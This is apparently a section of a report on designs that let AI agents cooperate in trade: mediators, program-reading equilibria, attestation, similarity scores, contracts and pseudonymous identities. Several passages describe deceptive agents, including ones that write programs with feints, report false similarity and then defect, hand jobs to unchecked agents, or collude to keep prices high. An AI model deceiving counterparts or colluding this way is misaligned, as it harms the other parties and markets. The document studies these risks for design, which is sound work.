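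*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) defines a mediator that may act only for those who delegate to it, while everyone else keeps control of their own move. In deployment, the mediator has to hold the goods, money or passwords it needs to act, and an agent must not be able to take them back after delegating. This gives a dishonest or hacked mediator control of both sides of the deal.

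An honest mediator can also fail by pursuing the wrong goal. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a lopsided prisoner's dilemma in which the highest total payoff required one agent to sacrifice. One mediator aimed only for the highest total and imposed the sacrifice on that agent. The agent did better by defecting on its own, and both agents ended up defecting. A mediator that also had to keep both agents willing to delegate did much better, though its total fell short of the maximum. A platform that runs a mediator to maximise its own sales could lose one side of the market in the same way.

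### Programs that read each other

Software can show a stranger how it will decide, which people can't do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. If both players submit the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", each gets 2 in the swap. A player that submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs. In a single play, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

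Cooperation that depends on identical text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison with a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its logic proves only true statements.

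Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a system of logic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system can prove that both cooperate, and they do. The result holds even if different people wrote the two programs in different languages.

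FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues see this as a flaw. Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. A principal who cares only about earnings would choose PrudentBot, but the market's operator would probably prefer FairBot.

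Proofs about real software are much harder to find. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are often very far from efficient. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted arbitrary programs that could read each other's code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. A program can also run its opponent's program to see what it does, but if the opponent is doing the same, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by having each program skip the simulation and cooperate with a small probability, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends.

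Language models can now read an opponent's code and estimate what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when comments and revealing class names were removed, and 84% when every name was scrambled.

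Suppose that an agent's counterpart reads its program correctly with probability a, and hands over if it expects the agent to hand over. An honest program then earns 2a on average. A cheating program earns 3 when the counterpart misreads it and 1 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2a. The honest program earns more when a is above 75%. An accuracy of 88% would be enough, but people wrote most of these strategies to win tournaments, not to fool a reader. In later games, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to deceive where it helped, and those agents wrote programs with feints. These agents did not earn much more than their opponents, which is mildly reassuring.

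In Glass, each player writes its strategy in plain English instead of code, and a language model applies it after reading the other player's strategy. Each player chooses whether to share a sum equally or take it all. In a tournament of nine strategies, the top scorer shared with exactly those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared finished eighth, and the one that always took finished ninth.

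With the sum Glass uses, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so a cooperative strategy loses far more if others misread it than if it misreads someone else. This ratio also makes cooperation much easier than in the swap, where a player gains only twice as much from receiving as it loses by giving.

### Proving which program is running

None of this helps if an agent shows one program and runs another. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by having a shared computer run both programs, but two companies' agents normally run on separate machines.

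*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a computer's hardware, like the one where a phone keeps fingerprint data. It can produce a signed proof that a particular program is running there unmodified, which others can check remotely. An identity credential doesn't prove this. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

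The behaviour of an agent built on a language model depends on more than its program. A principal can make an honest shopping agent dishonest by adding a line to its instructions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares the model, the tools and a digital fingerprint of the instructions with approved versions before the agent runs, and blocks the agent if anything differs. The paper tests the system only in a simulation. The system also doesn't check other agents that a request reaches later, so a seller's agent could pass the check and then hand the job to one that would have failed it.

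Firms also have good reasons to keep their agents' instructions secret. If a buyer's agent has orders to pay up to $80, a seller that reads them will ask for $80. But the other side learns almost nothing about whether a secret program is honest from a proof that it is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a compromise in which an auditor inspects the code privately and ties its findings to the code's fingerprint. The counterpart then checks that the running agent has the same fingerprint. Each update needs a new audit, so this suits a standard agent with millions of users better than one that a small firm adjusts every week.

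### Agents that expect to decide alike

An agent may not need to read its counterpart's code if it has good reason to think they both decide in the same way. Hofstadter (1985) made this argument about people in *Metamagical Themas*. If reason alone settles what to do in a symmetric dilemma, all rational players must reach the same answer, just as two pupils who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Then either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and everyone prefers the first outcome. He called this reasoning superrationality.

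He tested it on twenty friends, each of whom made one choice that counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each. The six who cooperated earned $15 each, and several of them gave reasons unrelated to the argument. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

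Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's friends who defected, said that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Philosophers call this reasoning causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory holds that an agent should also consider what its choice reveals about the choices of others like it. Hofstadter's friends had only a vague idea of how alike they were, so Nagel's view was natural. Two copies of one model with the same instructions have much better grounds for expecting to choose alike, but philosophers still disagree about whether that should affect what each copy chooses.

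Suppose two agents that accept the evidential argument both intend to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and one considers defecting. Let b be the chance that its counterpart would make the same change of plan. If it defects, it expects 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 − 2b. Cooperating yields 2, so it is better when b is above one half. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, prove that above this threshold, full cooperation is the only equilibrium under this reasoning. In the traveler's dilemma, b has to exceed two-thirds.

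*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the philosophical dispute by looking at the principals who choose the agents. Each agent sees one number, a slightly noisy measure of how different the two agents' rules are, and cooperates if the number is below a threshold set by its principal. A principal who lowers the threshold so that its agent defects more often also makes the two rules less alike. The other agent then sees a larger difference and defects more often too, which is an ordinary effect of the principal's choice.

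If the noise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one principal then lowers its threshold by 0.1, its agent defects 20% of the time and the other agent 10% of the time. With the swap's payoffs, the first principal gains 0.2 from its own agent's defections and loses 0.2 from the other agent's, so cooperation only just holds. It would hold more firmly if each side gained more from the other's cooperation.

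Oesterheld and colleagues also trained simple neural networks on a more complicated version of the game. The networks ended up defecting in all 26 runs in which they learned from scratch. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, and 26 of those runs ended in partial cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after this first stage but became less cooperative when they trained against each other.

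### When the similarity score means nothing

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their counterpart, from 0% to 100%, and had them play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, having switched completely by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%, while GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned their own payoff far more than anyone else's welfare, so most of them seem to have cooperated because they thought it would raise their own payoff.

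At this stage the researchers made up the scores and told models that they came from a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas or personality. The choice of test made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at high scores even when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly discounted coin-toss scores, but when the score was 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

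Another weakness, which appeared with real scores, is that cooperation depends on how similarity is measured. On a hard exam of expert knowledge, five models gave such different answers that a score based on agreement led nearly all of them to defect, and they averaged 1.02 points in the game. When each model instead read another's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62. The models and the exam were the same in both cases, so the extra cooperation came from a measure that rated the models as more similar.

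A dishonest agent could report a high similarity and then defect, earning 3 against any model that relied on the score. A sound measure would have to predict how two agents choose in similar dilemmas and come from someone neither agent can influence. Nobody has such a measure yet. Agreement on ordinary questions is a poor substitute, since two agents can give the same answers to 95% of them and have different instructions about cheating. Similarity could also help rival sellers that run on the same model keep prices high.

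Similarity is therefore the least ready of the four designs for use with real money, although it may already affect how agents behave when they recognise that the other agent runs on the same model.

### When a contract for every deal is worth the fee

Tewolde proposes that each design come with a "mechanism card" listing the infrastructure it needs, what it guarantees and how it has failed in tests. Someone choosing a design for a particular market would also need to know how often the agents there meet again.

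Suppose each agent earns 2 from a completed swap and 1 otherwise. Suppose also that regular partners always complete the swap, that strangers who will never meet again do so only under a contract, and that a contract always works but costs each agent a fee f. If a share s of encounters are one-shot, agents earn an average of 2 − s without contracts and 2 − f if the market requires a contract for every encounter. The requirement is worthwhile when s is greater than f. For example, if the fee is 0.1, a tenth of the gain from one honest swap, the requirement is worthwhile when more than 10% of encounters are one-shot.

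Relying on reputation can leave an agent worse off than having no protection. An agent that distrusts a stranger keeps what it has and gets a payoff of 1, while an agent that trusts a stranger's fake rating hands it over and gets 0. The table shows average payoffs with a fee of 0.1, pessimistically assuming that every one-shot stranger cheats unless a contract prevents it.

| Policy | 5% one-shot | 20% one-shot | 80% one-shot |
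|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone's rating | 1.90 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Distrust strangers, no contracts | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Contract for every encounter | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Contract with strangers only | 1.995 | 1.98 | 1.92 |

Adding an unnecessary contract lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1, while leaving out a needed one lowers it by 1 if the agent is wary and 2 if it is trusting. A designer who doesn't know how common one-shot encounters are should therefore lean towards contracts, as long as the fee is small compared with the gain from a deal.

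When deals differ in size, the designer should use the share of one-shot dealings by value. The first section's shopping agent makes 80 regular purchases of $1 and 20 one-time purchases of $50. If an honest purchase is worth 10% more to the buyer than it costs, the agent would miss $100 of gains on the 20 large purchases without contracts, so it could pay up to $1 per purchase for contracts on all 100. If it used the share by encounters, 20%, it would conclude that contracts were worth only about 22 cents each.

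On the same assumption, however, a buyer gains only about half a cent from the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents. A contract that costs more than that isn't worth having, even if every encounter is one-shot, and buying in small steps is cheaper.

Besides fees, contracts impose deposits and delays on regular partners. An agent that makes 1,000 one-dollar purchases a day, each with a $2 deposit locked up for a day, must tie up $2,000 to spend $1,000. Even a one-hour cancellation period would prevent an agent from sending a supplier a new request every few seconds. Regular partners can avoid most of these problems by signing one contract for a whole month.

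The cheapest policy in the table uses contracts only with strangers, but an agent can't always tell in advance who will become a regular partner. It could require a contract for the first few deals, drop it once the other side has delivered, and bring it back for an unusually large order.

### Lasting identities and privacy

Dropping the contract safely requires a persistent identity, just as reputation does. A persistent identity also makes contracts cheaper, because a judge can ask for a smaller deposit from an agent with a long history of paying what it owes, and someone who has lost money knows whom to pursue.

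The objection to giving an agent a permanent name is that a name that lets a seller recognise a returning customer also lets others track that customer. A personal agent may buy medicine, book a lawyer and apply for jobs in the same week. If it uses the same name for all three, anyone who can compare the records learns things that its principal might not tell a close friend. Sellers could also work out from past purchases how much the principal is willing to pay. People already face some of this, but an agent that handles most of a person's errands would leave a much more complete record.

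Direct reciprocity can work even if an agent uses a different name with each partner. An agent can use one permanent name with its grocer and another with its pharmacy. Each shop recognises its own customer, but the two can't link their records by name, so neither learns if the customer cheated the other. A shop also needs some assurance that a customer it has banned won't return under a second name. The certified pseudonyms in Friedman and Resnick's scheme could provide that assurance.

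For facts other than past conduct, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends selective disclosure. For example, an agent can use cryptography to prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. This protects privacy well if sellers ask only for what they need, but much less if every shop demands proof of age, address and income before quoting a price.

An agent that wants no lasting name can offer a deposit instead, because the third party holding the money can keep it without knowing who the agent is. With the swap's payoffs, the agent would have to tie up a little more than 1 for each deal under way. A wealthy principal could easily afford that, but one with little money might have to give up some privacy to trade on the same terms.
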